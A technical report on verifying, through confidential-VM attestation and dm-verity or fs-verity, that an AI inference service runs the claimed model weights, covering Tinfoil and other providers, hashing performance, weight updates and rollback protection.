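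Confidential Containers uses software called Kata to run each group of containers in its own small virtual machine. Wang and colleagues criticise it for attesting the guest operating system but not the containers. This criticism doesn't apply to every system built on Kata. Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* describes one whose measured startup data includes a policy that permits only approved containers and processes.

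### Tinfoil's chain from boot to client

According to Tinfoil's documentation, the root hash is inside a configuration file, and the kernel command line contains the SHA-256 hash of that file. Tinfoil's blog post of February 2026, updated in June, instead describes the root hash reaching dm-verity through the kernel command line. The documentation is the better guide to the current system because it describes the boot step that checks the file, and the block of settings that customers paste into the file includes the root hash. A later passage in the blog post, on private models, also puts the root hash in the configuration.

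In both designs, changing the root hash changes the launch measurement. The current design also relies on the boot program to check the configuration file. The blog post says the root hash "shows up in the attestation report", but it therefore does so only indirectly.

For Gemma 4 31B, the chain works as follows.

1. The operator commits a configuration containing Gemma's reference string to a public GitHub repository and tags a release. An automated workflow computes the expected measurements, signs them and records them in Sigstore's transparency log.
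2. The host starts the CVM, and the processor measures everything up to the command line, which contains the configuration's hash.
3. The boot program checks the configuration file against that hash, then mounts the Gemma volume with the root hash from the file. The proxy and inference server start last.
4. The CVM generates new encryption keys at each boot and requests a report that covers the public keys.
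5. The client fetches the report and the signed measurements. It verifies both signatures, compares the measurements and checks that the server is using a key from the report. If any check fails, the client sends no prompt.

The client can get this material from Tinfoil's caching servers without trusting them. The client has AMD's root certificate built in and checks Sigstore's signatures itself, so a caching server can withhold a document but can't forge one.

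A transparency log is a public record whose operator can add entries but not change or remove them. Tinfoil has to record every release it wants clients to accept in the log. Otherwise, it could secretly sign a special set of measurements for one customer. But somebody still has to check what each release contains. If Tinfoil released a configuration with the root hash of a quantized Gemma, the log entry would be valid, and a client that accepts any release from the repository would accept this one.

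A user who wants particular weights therefore has to pin a release. A beta version of Tinfoil's verifier lets the user do this by specifying a release tag, the SHA-256 digest of the deployment file, or both. The verifier also requires a statement, by default no more than seven days old, that the release is still current. This should limit how long a host can keep using an old configuration after Tinfoil has withdrawn it.

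On Tinfoil's shared inference service, the client checks a router instead of the machine that runs Gemma. The router runs in its own CVM, reads each request and forwards it to a machine with the right model. Its measured code includes a fixed list that pairs each model name with a repository. For each model machine, the router verifies the machine's attestation report, finds the latest release in the paired repository and compares their measurements. It repeats the check periodically and whenever the machine's key changes.

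So the report that the client verifies doesn't cover Gemma's root hash, even indirectly. If Tinfoil published a release with different weights in the same repository, the router would accept it. The router's own measurement would stay the same, so pinning the router's release wouldn't prevent this. The change would be public, but the user would have to look for it.

The router makes this possible by publishing the current release and expected measurement for each model. A user can fetch the list over the verified connection, read the configuration in that release and compare its root hash with the one produced by a rebuild. Each response also names the machine that served it. Tinfoil warns that users may not be able to connect to the model machines directly, so they usually have to rely on the router's check.

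### Confer, dstack, Cohere and Venice

Other services use dm-verity in their attestation but describe it as protecting the operating system. Whether it also protects the weights depends on where each service stores them.

Confer is an AI assistant for private conversations. openinertia's *Confer Image*, a fork of the project's image repository, puts the root file system's hash on the measured command line. Clients compare the measurements with a signed manifest in a transparency log, and third parties can rebuild the image. The listed contents include Ubuntu, NVIDIA drivers, vLLM and the Java software for Confer's proxy, but not the weights. The root hash covers the weights if they are stored in the root file system. If vLLM downloads them or reads them from another disk, they need a separate check. The repository's description doesn't mention such a check or say where the weights are stored,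 so it doesn't establish that attestation covers them.

dstack leaves the weights to the application. Its command line contains the root file system's hash and size, and RTMR3 contains the hash of the compose file. A developer could put the weights in a container image and identify that image by its digest in the compose file, and then the compose hash would cover them. If the application downloads them after startup, they go onto a data disk. zkSecurity describes that disk as encrypted, but no value in the report identifies its contents. Environment variables are another gap, because the compose file lists the names of permitted variables without their values. If a variable chooses the model, the compose hash is the same for every choice.

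Cohere runs its Model Vault Encrypted service on AMD and Intel machines. On the AMD machines, a virtual TPM (a software version of a computer's security chip) holds registers that work like Intel's. One register covers the command line, which contains the root file system's hash, and another covers the container policy. On the Intel machines, the RTMR3 register covers the inference software and its configuration. Cohere doesn't list the weights among the measured items on either type of machine, and its *Security Model* mentions them only as something the model provider supplies. The container policy would cover the weights if they were inside an approved container image, but Cohere doesn't say that they are.

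These gaps aren't evidence that any of the services runs the wrong model. The services mainly promise that nobody else can read a user's prompts, and keeping that promise depends much more on the code than on the weights.

The encrypted tier of Venice, an AI service, is a clearer case. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, which Bednar published in August 2026, audits the route that prompts take through it. Bednar had written a proxy program for using the service. The proxy encrypts each prompt to a key from an Intel attestation report. A gateway operated by Phala decrypts the prompt and passes it to an attested router, which sends it to a GPU machine. Bednar found that the measured claims included neither the serving software nor the model weights, so a user could verify the gateway correctly and still have no evidence of which model wrote the answer.

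### From a valid report to the model that answers

Suppose a client has checked a valid report from a Tinfoil model machine, and the matching configuration contains the root hash of Google's Gemma 4 31B. Seven other things must be true before the client can conclude that the answers to the user's prompts come from Google's weights.

#### The hardware is genuine

The signature on a report shows only that somebody used a valid attestation key. Flashbots warns that an attacker with physical access to a machine might extract such a key, and that even a few leaked bits can be enough. The attacker could then sign a report for an ordinary computer and claim any root hash without running dm-verity. A report identifies the processor's model and microcode but not its location, so the user can't tell whether the machine is in a guarded data centre or in the attacker's possession.

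Clients can reject processors that have outdated firmware or allow debugging, and Cohere's policy checks for both. Bednar argues that a processor manufacturer is unlikely to help a small AI company forge reports, because doing so would ruin the manufacturer's reputation. This is plausible, but someone who extracts a key from a machine in their possession could forge reports without the manufacturer's help. Protection against that attack depends on the data centre's physical security and on the manufacturer revoking stolen keys.

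#### The measurement covers every input that matters

Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system whose attestation measurements didn't cover environment variables. A malicious insider at Meta could therefore have set `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes a program load an extra library when it starts. The attestation would have remained valid while the insider's code ran inside the protected machine. In a weight server, such a library could alter the tensors after dm-verity had checked them.

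Meta now restricts the characters that environment variables can contain and checks for dangerous variables such as `LD_PRELOAD`. Trail of Bits recommends treating everything a protected machine loads as hostile unless the boot measurements cover it. An auditor of a weight server can apply this rule by listing its unmeasured inputs, such as secrets and downloads, and checking whether any could change how the server loads or uses the model.

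#### The boot code refuses other volumes

A boot program could log a mismatch and mount the volume anyway, and the configuration would look the same. But the measurement would change, because it covers the program. Tinfoil publishes the source code and says anyone can rebuild its CVM image byte for byte. An auditor can therefore read the code that handles a mismatch and confirm that it belongs to the measured image.

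Changing one block of a test volume is a useful extra check, because reading that block should then fail. This test proves less than reading the code, since a program could be written to enforce the root hash only during tests. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel can also require a trusted signature on the root hash before it creates the device, but this wouldn't stop the host from substituting another model signed with the same key.

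#### The server loads only from the verified volume

A machine can mount the right volume but serve a different model, which might be included in the container image or downloaded by the server. Tinfoil's example configuration for Gemma includes the server's launch command, whose `--model` option gives a path ending in the root hash. It also identifies the container image by its digest. An auditor can check that the path matches the root hash and then inspect the image for another model or for code that ignores the option.

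The model name in a reply doesn't prove which model produced it, because the operator can set the name to any text with a separate launch option, `--served-model-name`. The path in the example contains the root hash, but if a customer makes a model available only to certain containers, the path contains a name the customer chose instead. The auditor then has to look up that name in the configuration to find the root hash.

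#### The server uses the weights as published

A server can read Google's exact weights and then compute with different ones. For example, vLLM can quantize weights as it loads them, and it can apply adapters, but neither changes the root hash. The root hash alone therefore doesn't rule out silent quantization, one of the problems Tinfoil built Modelwrap to solve.

The rest of the configuration fills most of this gap. An operator would normally turn on quantization or adapters in the launch command, and Tinfoil's example turns on neither. Any explicit limit on the context window would also appear in that command. The container's digest fixes the version of vLLM and therefore its default settings. vLLM can also load adapters on request while running, if the operator allows it, but the example exposes only three paths externally, for chat, the list of models and health checks.

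An auditor should also look at the container's writable storage. The example's temporary file systems, of 512 MB and 2 GB, are far too small for another copy of Gemma but could hold an adapter, so the auditor has to make sure that no code in the container fetches one.

#### Nothing changes the weights in memory

dm-verity no longer protects the weights once they are in GPU memory. The hardware is supposed to keep the host out, so the main remaining danger is other software inside the CVM. If an attacker exploits a bug in the inference server and changes the weights, the launch measurement doesn't change, and a new attestation report looks the same as the old one.

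Remote login makes this much easier. *Is private inference real yet?*, amiller's May 2026 comparison of providers' attestations, reported that all the Phala models available through a service called RedPill ran on development images. A startup script gave the operator access over SSH, the usual protocol for remote login. The measurement covered that script, so a careful client could find the back door but could only respond by refusing to use the machine. Bednar found that somebody might be able to add an SSH key for the administrator account on Venice's gateway, and that the attestation wouldn't show whether they had.

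The best remedy is to leave such access out of the image. NVIDIA's reference design includes only the software that inference needs and disables SSH and interactive login. This gives an attacker fewer ways in, although no measurement can show that the remaining software is free of bugs.

#### The request reaches this machine

A dishonest operator could show the user a genuine report from one machine and send the prompt to another. To prevent this, the CVM generates a key pair, keeps the private key in protected memory and has the processor sign a report that covers the public key. The client encrypts its prompt to that key, so no other machine can read it. zkSecurity explains that without this link, an attacker could attach a valid report to a certificate for a key of their own. Similarly, Cohere tells customers not to rely on the attestation details in its web app, because nothing ties the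 display to their connection.

Tinfoil puts a hash of each machine's attestation report into a certificate for its own domain to distinguish its machines from a stranger's confidential VM with identical measurements. This distinction matters less for identifying the model, since the stranger's machine would have to load the same weights.

If a prompt passes through several machines, each one has to verify the next and refuse to forward the prompt if the check fails. Tinfoil says its router does this. On Venice's route, Bednar found that the gateway recorded the result of the check but didn't reliably stop when it failed. Two months earlier, Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) had announced forwarding that stops when a check fails, and signed receipts for each request. Bednar's audit suggests that users have to check whether their own route uses these features, even when the gateway's operator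 offers them.

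## What verification costs when loading large models

dm-verity takes up disk space for its hash tree, and it takes processing time when an operator builds the image and when a server reads it. It adds nothing to inference if the weights stay in GPU memory, because the server no longer reads them from disk. Operators mainly notice the reading cost, since a machine that is still loading its model can't answer prompts.

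### Tinfoil's benchmark

Tinfoil packed three models and published their sizes and build times. The other two columns follow by arithmetic.

| Model | Size | Hash tree at 0.8% | Build time | Build rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 4 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 1.5 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 4.4 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

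The hash tree adds little to a model's size, but packing the model temporarily takes much more disk space. According to the code documentation for Tinfoil's packer, the encrypted format leaves the unencrypted image on disk next to the encrypted one. With the original files, that makes three copies, or about 1.7 TB for a private model the size of Kimi K2.

Tinfoil says that most of the build time is spent writing the file-system image and computing hashes. It doesn't say whether its build times include the download. An operator spends this time once per release, and an auditor who rebuilds the image spends it again. With fs-verity, every server has to build its own hash trees.

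To measure how much verification slows reading, Tinfoil read all of each model's files with an empty page cache, so dm-verity checked every block as it came from disk. On a fast NVMe drive, this took about 80% longer than reading without verification, which is a drop in throughput of about 44%.

Tinfoil's article doesn't give the processor, the drive, the kernel version or the number of threads that read the files, or say whether the test ran inside a CVM. The company measured its own product, but a vendor has little reason to overstate this slowdown. The test only measured reading files. A real start also includes booting the machine, copying tensors to the GPU and preparing the inference server, so total startup time should grow by less than 80%.

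### Where the time goes

Kimi K2 has about 135 million data blocks, and the kernel hashes each one on the CPU. User-submitted results for the *OpenSSL 3.1* benchmark on OpenBenchmarking.org average 339 GB/s for SHA-256 on machines with 256 AMD Zen 4 cores, or about 1.3 GB/s per core with every core busy. At this rate, one core takes about seven minutes to hash the model's 554 GB. Spreading the work over several cores shortens the wait, but the total processor time stays the same.

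Besides computing the hash, dm-verity spends time on calls into the kernel's cryptography code for each block. Eric Biggers reduced and simplified these calls in a 2024 Linux kernel patch, which made dm-verity's hashing about 15% faster on x86 processors and about 5% faster on ARM ones without changing the hash function.

**Waiting for hash blocks.** The kernel can't check a data block until it has the hash block that covers it. Kimi K2's hash tree has about 1.06 million hash blocks on its lowest level. If the kernel fetched each one separately and waited 0.1 ms for the drive each time, the waits would total about 106 seconds. dm-verity avoids most of this by fetching these blocks in groups of 64, which takes only about 16,500 fetches. It also starts fetching them when it passes on the data request, so the two reads can overlap.

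In Linux kernel code from October 2025, dm-verity hashes the data blocks of a single read request on one core. Different requests can use different cores, depending on where the kernel schedules the work. Huckleberry (2023), in *fsverity*, removed a setting that had let the kernel check several requests in parallel even when their reads all finished on the same core. The setting caused long scheduling delays on ARM phones, and removing it made applications start about 30 ms sooner.

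Huckleberry made the same change to dm-verity in another Linux kernel commit. Random reads from a RAM disk rose from 42.4 to 212 MiB/s on an ARM processor with hardware hashing, but stayed at about 230 MiB/s on an x86 machine. The change clearly benefits phones, but on a model server, if all of a loader's requests finish on one core, that core may have to do most of the hashing while others are idle. Huckleberry couldn't reproduce earlier claims that the old setting helped on x86, but none of his tests resembled loading a model.

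A confidential VM usually has to copy data out of the buffer it shares with the host and encrypt the weights on their way to the GPU. Both steps are necessary even without dm-verity, so they belong in the baseline. They still affect how much time verification adds, because they can slow the supply of data and take processor time from hashing.

If the weights are private, dm-crypt also has to decrypt them. Red Hat's *fio striped aio*, an undated set of disk tests, suggests that decryption needn't reduce throughput if enough requests are in progress at once. Four NVMe drives delivered 12.2 GiB/s both with and without dm-crypt, and decryption took about 10% of the CPU's time. The test used 56 parallel jobs with up to 32 requests each and didn't run in a CVM. SHA-256 hashing would be more likely to reduce throughput at that speed, because it would occupy about ten cores at 1.3 GB/s per core.

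### A simple model of loading time

Let D be the rate at which data reaches the CVM's page cache without verification, and H the combined rate at which the available cores can hash it. If the machine hashes one part of the file while it reads the next, the slower of the two activities sets the pace:

rate = min(D, H)

If the machine reads a part, hashes it and only then starts on the next part, the times add up:

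rate = 1 / (1/D + 1/H)

D is often well below the drive's advertised speed. In Red Hat's *random on filesystem* test, which also used four NVMe drives, 56 jobs reading through a file system and the page cache reached only 3,672 MiB/s, less than a third of the speed in the other Red Hat test. Neither test checked any hashes. The tests differ in several ways, including how many requests each job made at once, so the page cache may not account for the whole difference.

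For a 554 GB load, assume D is 4 GB/s, close to Red Hat's result through the page cache, and that each core hashes 1.3 GB/s. Without verification, the load takes 2 minutes 19 seconds.

| Cores hashing | H | Reading and hashing overlap | One after the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3 GB/s | 7 min 6 s | 9 min 25 s |
| 4 | 5.2 GB/s | 2 min 19 s | 4 min 5 s |
| 16 | 20.8 GB/s | 2 min 19 s | 2 min 45 s |

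With four cores, verification adds nothing to the loading time when overlap is complete and 77% when there is none. Real loading times will usually fall between the two columns, plus any time spent waiting for hash blocks.

Tinfoil's 80% slowdown could come from either kind of load. With D at 4 GB/s, a machine that reads and hashes in turn would take 80% longer to load if it hashed at 5 GB/s. A machine that overlaps reading and hashing completely would take 80% longer if it hashed at 2.2 GB/s. The first machine could eliminate the slowdown by keeping more requests in progress, while the second would need more cores or faster hashing.

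The percentage slowdown also depends on the storage. If these two machines loaded the model from a network disk at 1 GB/s, verification would make the first 20% slower and wouldn't slow the second. At 8 GB/s, the slowdowns would be 160% and 260%, although neither machine would take longer to load the model than it did at 4 GB/s. An operator therefore can't apply Tinfoil's 80% to a machine with a different drive or processor.

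### Kernel changes in 2025 and 2026

Three recent changes reduce the cost of verification. The measurements in the table come from the people who wrote the patches.

| Linux version | Feature | Change | Measured effect on reads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6.18 | fs-verity | Hashes two data blocks at once | About 35% more throughput |
| 6.19 | dm-verity | Hashes two data blocks at once | About 35% more throughput |
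| 7.0 | fs-verity | Requests hash blocks earlier | From 2.4–2.6 to 3.5–3.9 GB/s |

#### Two hashes at once

SHA-256 processes a 4 KB block in 64-byte pieces, and each step needs the result of the previous one. A single hash therefore rarely has enough independent work to keep a modern core executing several instructions at once. Biggers (2025) added code to *lib/crypto* that alternates the instructions for two hashes, so many processors can compute both in nearly the time one would take. This method suits dm-verity and fs-verity because they usually have many blocks of the same size to hash.

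In the patch for x86 processors, also titled *lib/crypto*, Biggers (2025) reported how much faster each processor hashed 4,096-byte messages.

| Processor | Increase in hashing speed |
| --- | --- |
| AMD Zen 4 | 98% |
| AMD Zen 1 | 84% |
| AMD Zen 5 | 64% |
| Intel Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids | 38% |
| Intel Ice Lake, server version | 4% |

AMD processors gain more from two-way interleaved hashing because they can run several SHA-256 instructions at once, which current Intel processors mostly can't. *Optimize dm-verity using 2-way interleaved SHA-256 hashing* (Biggers, 2025) reports a gain of up to 70% on ARM.

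Read throughput rises less than hashing speed, because faster hashing doesn't speed up the disk. Suppose a machine reads and hashes in turn, spending half its time on each. If hashing becomes 98% faster, overall throughput rises by about 33%. Biggers saw a gain of roughly 35% in tests with an empty cache on ARM and x86, but he warned that the figure was hard to measure because it "jumps around a lot".

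The method works on pairs of data blocks within one read request, so a request for a single 4 KB block gains nothing. The code doesn't pair hash blocks, which makes little difference because there are so few of them. The fs-verity patch (Biggers, 2025, *fsverity*) also leaves tree building unchanged, so installing a checkpoint with fs-verity takes as long as before.

fs-verity received the change in Linux 6.18, for which Biggers (2025), in *Interleaved SHA-256 hashing support for 6.18*, sent the pull request. dm-verity followed one version later, with Torvalds's *Merge tag 'for-6.19/dm-changes'*. Tinfoil said it planned to use the new version soon. If its machines gained exactly 35%, its slowdown would fall from 80% to about 33%. On a recent Intel processor that reads and hashes in turn, the 38% gain in hashing would reduce it only to about 58%.

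The relevant kernel version is the one inside the CVM, not the one on the host. An operator who upgrades that kernel also has to publish new expected measurements.

#### Requesting fs-verity's hashes earlier

Before Linux 7.0, fs-verity requested hash blocks only after the data had arrived. If a hash block wasn't in memory, the kernel had to wait for the disk a second time. To reduce these waits, the kernel also fetched the hash blocks that came next, up to one for every four data pages in the request.

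Hellwig (2026), in *fsverity*, changed the kernel so that when a program reads a file, it requests the hash blocks it will need from every level of the tree alongside the data. The hashes are then usually in memory by the time the data arrives. In Hellwig's test, the speed of sequential 64 KB reads rose by about half, from 2.4–2.6 GB/s to 3.5–3.9 GB/s.

Hellwig (2026) measured this on one virtual machine with `dd`, a simple copying program. In *fsverity cleanups, speedup and memory usage optimization v2*, he said he hadn't managed to run `fio`, the more thorough disk benchmark that Red Hat used. He expected random reads to gain even more but hadn't measured them.

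Biggers (2026) sent the change to Torvalds on 11 February 2026 in *fsverity updates for 7.0*. The Linux kernel (2026) commit log for 22 February includes a fix to the new code.

#### Why the gains don't add up

Hellwig's change applies only to fs-verity, and dm-verity already requested its hash blocks early, so the 35% and 50% figures can't be added to predict an 85% speedup for dm-verity. The Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'for-7.0/dm-changes'* lists work on dm-verity's error correction and signing keys, but no similar change to how it fetches hashes.

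Adding the figures would be wrong for fs-verity too. The code Hellwig modified could already hash two blocks at once, so if his processor supported this, his starting speed of 2.4–2.6 GB/s included the gain from doing so.

Even if the two changes were independent, their combined effect would depend on how much of the work overlapped. Suppose a load spends 4 seconds reading data, 2 seconds waiting for hash blocks and 4 seconds hashing, one after another. Doubling the hashing speed saves 2 seconds, as does eliminating the waits, so either change alone raises throughput by 25%. Together they cut the load to 6 seconds and raise throughput by 67%, more than the sum of the separate gains. If reading and hashing already overlapped completely and the disk was the slower of the two, neither change would raise throughput.

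### Sequential, parallel and memory-mapped loading

Whether reading and hashing overlap depends partly on the loader. Tinfoil doesn't compare loaders. Hellwig and Red Hat didn't test any, so their results show only how the storage path can perform under each access pattern.

A sequential loader reads one shard from beginning to end, then the next. The kernel detects this pattern and reads ahead, so the disk can fetch new data while a core hashes what has already arrived. However, one core may end up doing most of the hashing. This is less of a problem than the 1.3 GB/s figure suggests, because a core can run faster when the others are idle and can now hash two blocks at once. Hellwig's `dd` test also read sequentially. At its speed of 3.5–3.9 GB/s, reading 554 GB would take about two and a half minutes, though his virtual disk may have been faster than a real one.

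A parallel loader reads several shards, or several parts of one shard, at the same time. The requests can finish on different cores, which then hash the data simultaneously. More requests are also queued at the drive, so it is rarely idle while the CPU works. If the CVM has spare cores, this pattern hides verification time best, so it is the first thing to try when a single-threaded loader is slow under dm-verity.

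A loader that memory-maps the weights reads them through page faults. If it goes through a tensor in file order, the kernel can read ahead much as it does for a sequential loader. If it jumps around the file, the thread often has to wait for the disk and then for the hashing.

For example, if each fault causes the kernel to read 128 KB and nothing overlaps, loading 554 GB takes about 4.2 million requests. At an assumed 0.1 ms per request, the thread spends about seven minutes waiting for the drive. Hashing at 1.3 GB/s adds another seven minutes. Reading each shard in order before the loader accesses it would avoid most of the waiting, if the CVM has enough memory to keep the shard in its page cache.

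When several worker processes read the same data, the kernel can end up hashing it repeatedly if the page cache is too small to hold it. If eight workers each read the whole 554 GB checkpoint and the cache keeps none of it, the kernel hashes about 4.4 TB. There is less repetition if each worker reads only its own part, or if all workers load the same shard at about the same time.

### When the cost matters

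For a server that starts rarely, the added load time is negligible. In the 4 GB/s example, an 80% slowdown adds 111 seconds to each load of Kimi K2, or 0.004% of a 30-day run.

To save money, an operator may scale an unpopular model to zero, shutting down every machine that serves it and starting one when a request arrives. The first user then waits for the whole load, including the extra 111 seconds. At 20 starts a day, the extra loading time totals 37 minutes. For a small model like Gemma 3 270M, the same slowdown adds only about a tenth of a second.

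A new CVM starts with an empty page cache, so it has to hash every block it receives, even if the host still has the image in memory. Reading from the host's memory can be faster than reading from a drive, which makes hashing a larger share of the loading time. Restarting only the inference server inside a running CVM can avoid hashing the weights again if they are still in the CVM's cache. An operator who needs quick responses can also keep one machine running with the model loaded.

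Verification slows a server most when it has to page in weights during inference. Suppose a CPU server has less memory than its model needs and has to read 1 GB of weights from disk for each token it generates. At 4 GB/s, reading takes 0.25 seconds. If the server then hashes the data at 5 GB/s, verification adds 0.2 seconds, and the maximum speed drops from 4 tokens per second to about 2.2.

The option `check_at_most_once` would remove most of this delay, but it would let a hostile host change the weights between reads. It is safer to give the CVM enough memory for the whole model and lock the weights there, which llama.cpp can do with `--mlock`. The kernel then checks each block as it loads and does not need to read it from disk again.

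## Replacing weights when every change produces a new root hash

dm-verity volumes are read-only, so new weights need a new volume with a new root hash, even if the publisher has changed only one line of one file.

### One update, from commit to deployment

Suppose Google publishes a new commit of Gemma 4 31B, and a company running the model on Tinfoil wants to move from its release v1.2.3 to v1.2.4. The documentation on model weights and Tinfoil's *Updating* describe the procedure.

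1. The operator runs `tinfoil model update`. This finds the latest commit on Hugging Face, downloads the files that have changed and packs a new image. The operator can also name a particular commit, which is safer because nobody at the company may have looked at the latest one.
2. The operator puts the new commit and reference string in the configuration. In Tinfoil's example, the server's launch command also contains the root hash, as part of the path to the weights, so the operator has to change that too. A container that mounts the model by name doesn't need this edit.
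3. The operator runs the release workflow. It creates the tag v1.2.4, then computes, signs and publishes the new expected measurements.
4. The operator selects v1.2.4 for the running machine. Until then, production stays on v1.2.3, because publishing a release doesn't deploy it.
5. A new CVM boots with the new configuration and mounts the new volume. On a single-GPU machine, it starts alongside the old one and takes over the traffic once it is healthy. A model that uses all eight of a host's GPUs leaves no room for a second copy, so the old CVM stops first and the service is down until the new one has loaded its weights.
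6. The operator deletes the old image. Tinfoil refuses the deletion while any configuration on that host still refers to the image.

Until the last step, the host stores both images, about 126 GB for Gemma. Keeping the old image for a few days allows a quick rollback. If the operator has already deleted it, repacking the old commit with the same pack schema produces the same root hash, so the old release works again without changes.

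With private weights, the owner also has to approve the new measurements, as in NVIDIA's reference design. The operator should get this approval before step 4, because Tinfoil's pre-update review doesn't contact the key server or check that the key server has authorised the release. Without approval, the new CVM can't decrypt its weights. A single-GPU service then keeps running on the old CVM, but an eight-GPU service has already stopped its old CVM.

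### A one-line change to the tokenizer

Now suppose that the new commit changes one line in the tokenizer's configuration and leaves every weight as it was.

| Part | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Weight shards already on the host | The packer reuses the downloads |
| Tokenizer configuration | The packer downloads the new version |
| File-system image | The packer builds a new one, with all 62.6 GB of data |
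| Hash tree | The packer computes every hash again |
| Configuration and expected measurements | The operator publishes new ones |
| CVM image and inference container | The new release uses the same ones |

A new commit changes Modelwrap's salt, so the packer has to recompute all 15.4 million hashes, even if the edit changes only one data block. If the salt stayed the same, the edit kept the file's length, and nothing else in the image changed, only that block and the four hash blocks on its path to the root would differ, and the packer would need to compute just five new hashes.

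Tinfoil describes building an image as one-time work, but an operator has to repeat it for every update. Rebuilding Gemma's image takes about a minute and a half at the rate of Tinfoil's larger benchmarks. The new CVM then has to read and check the whole volume.

The two root hashes don't show how small the change was. A user can compare the two commits on Hugging Face to see which files changed, but still has to rebuild the new volume to confirm that the new root hash belongs to the new commit.

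An operator who expects frequent tokenizer fixes could put the tokenizer on a separate small volume, since vLLM can load it from a different path than the weights. Each fix would then require only a new volume of a few megabytes.

### Four ways to authorise new weights

Tinfoil's procedure puts one fixed root hash in the measured configuration. Other designs avoid some of the rebuilding or let the operator change weights without a new release, but the client may then learn less from a valid attestation report.

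| Design | What the client learns from a valid report | Who can authorise a change | Does the launch measurement change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed root hash | The machine accepts one exact volume | Whoever can publish a release that clients accept | Yes |
| Signed root hash | The machine accepts any volume signed with a trusted key | Whoever holds the key | No |
| Base weights and adapters on separate volumes, with both root hashes in the configuration | The machine accepts one exact base and one exact adapter | Whoever can publish a release that clients accept | Yes |
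| fs-verity digests in a signed manifest | The machine accepts any set of files listed in a manifest signed with a trusted key | Whoever holds the key | No |

#### A signed root hash

The kernel can check a signature on a root hash when it creates a dm-verity device. According to a reviewer on Red Hat's mailing list, the operator builds a certificate into the kernel, signs the root hash with the matching key, loads the signature into a keyring (the kernel's store for keys and similar data) and refers to the signature in dm-verity's optional parameters.

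The kernel is then the same for every model signed with that key, so the operator can replace the weights without changing the launch measurement. But the client has to trust the key's holder to sign only the right weights. If the holder signs a quantized copy of Gemma, a machine that loads that copy produces a report that looks the same as before.

Even with the certificate built in, the kernel still accepts a dm-verity device created without a signature, according to documentation in a patch for the Yocto Project, which provides tools for building custom Linux systems. To prevent this, the operator has to add `dm_verity.require_signatures=1` to the kernel command line. The setting applies to every dm-verity device on the machine, including the root file system if it uses dm-verity.

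By default, the kernel trusts only certificates built into it. It can also use a secondary keyring, which accepts new certificates at run time if a certificate already in the keyring has signed them. This allows volumes signed with keys created after the kernel was built, according to a commit message in OpenBMC's copy of the kernel history. With this keyring, the launch measurement no longer determines the full list of people who can authorise weights.

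The signature covers the root hash but none of dm-verity's other parameters, such as the number of data blocks. The publisher must therefore also sign the volume's size, and the measured boot program must check it, so that the host can't hide part of the volume.

#### Separate volumes for adapters

Suppose a company uses Gemma with a 200 MB adapter and trains a new adapter every week. If the model and adapter are on one volume, the company has to pack 62.6 GB for each update. If they are on separate volumes, it packs only the adapter, and users who have already rebuilt the base volume don't have to do so again.

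Tinfoil's configuration accepts a list of models, each with its own root hash, and can make each one available to chosen containers. Its documentation doesn't mention adapters, but the list looks suitable for them. The server's launch command would have to name both the base model's volume and the adapter's. Each new adapter would still change the launch measurement and need a new release, because its root hash is in the configuration.

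The company could avoid weekly releases by keeping the base volume's root hash fixed and accepting any adapter signed with its key. Users would then know exactly which base weights were in use, but they would know less about the model's behaviour than they might assume, because an adapter can change it considerably.

#### A changing manifest

With fs-verity, the operator can install the corrected tokenizer file next to the existing shards, enable fs-verity on that file and sign a new manifest of paths and digests. Nobody has to build a new image or rehash the shards. A manifest can also contain a version number and an expiry date, which a dm-verity root hash cannot.

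The manifest can change without a new launch measurement only if the measured configuration contains the key that verifies the manifest's signature and not the manifest's hash. Users then know no more about which weights are being served than they would with a signed root hash. If the processor has a runtime register, measured code in either signed design can use it to record the hash of what it opens, which gives users more information.

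A fixed root hash is better for a service that promises to prove which model is running, despite the rebuilding, because every change of weights requires a release that outsiders can inspect. Signatures suit an owner who changes weights often and whose users already trust the owner's choice of model.

### Old weights with valid hashes

Rollback is harder to prevent than tampering. If a hostile host boots last month's confidential VM with last month's volume, every block passes verification, and the processor signs a genuine attestation report that accurately describes the old release.

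Storage researchers call the missing property state continuity, meaning that a system's state only moves forward and nobody can reintroduce old data unnoticed. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) lists deploying new software among the changes that state continuity should cover, and deploying new weights is much the same kind of change.

The CVM can't easily enforce this by itself. Tinfoil's machines keep nothing between boots unless a customer adds a writable volume, so an old CVM has no record that a newer release exists. An expiry date in the configuration wouldn't help if the CVM got the time from its host, because the host could set the clock back. The client and the key server are better placed to enforce it, since the host controls neither.

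#### Accepting only current releases

Tinfoil's beta verifier accepts a release only if it has a freshness witness, which is a statement that the release is still current. A witness expires after seven days by default. If a user specifies only a repository, the verifier accepts any release from it that has an unexpired witness, even if it isn't the latest. If the user specifies a tag or digest, the verifier accepts only that release and still requires a witness. A client pinned to v1.2.3 will therefore stop connecting within seven days of the last witness for v1.2.3.

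A client can also pin measurements directly. Tinfoil's Go library, documented on pkg.go.dev, has a function that creates a client from fixed measurements. Such a client rejects every other version, old or new, so it breaks at the next weight update. The measurements themselves have no expiry date.

#### Version rules

A client could store the highest version it has received and reject anything lower. This works only if the version number is in signed data. A new client has no stored version, so it needs a minimum version from a trusted source. The references that Tinfoil lists can specify one exact tag but not "v1.2.4 or later", so a customer would have to add the minimum-version check.

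Version rules also make it harder for an operator to roll back deliberately. If v1.2.4 is faulty, clients that have seen it will still refuse v1.2.3. The operator can republish the old configuration as v1.2.5. But if the two configurations are byte-for-byte identical and use the same CVM image, v1.2.3 and v1.2.5 have the same launch measurement, so a client has to get the version number from the signed release.

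#### Revocation

Sometimes a client has to reject an old version at once. In *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), Trail of Bits reported that a host with write access to the encrypted disks could exploit flaws in several confidential-computing systems. It told users to update and anyone who checks attestation reports to disallow versions from before the fix. Updating alone wouldn't have been enough, because a host could still boot the old software and obtain a valid report for it. Clients likewise need to reject a checkpoint with a dangerous fault, such as a chat template that leaks data.

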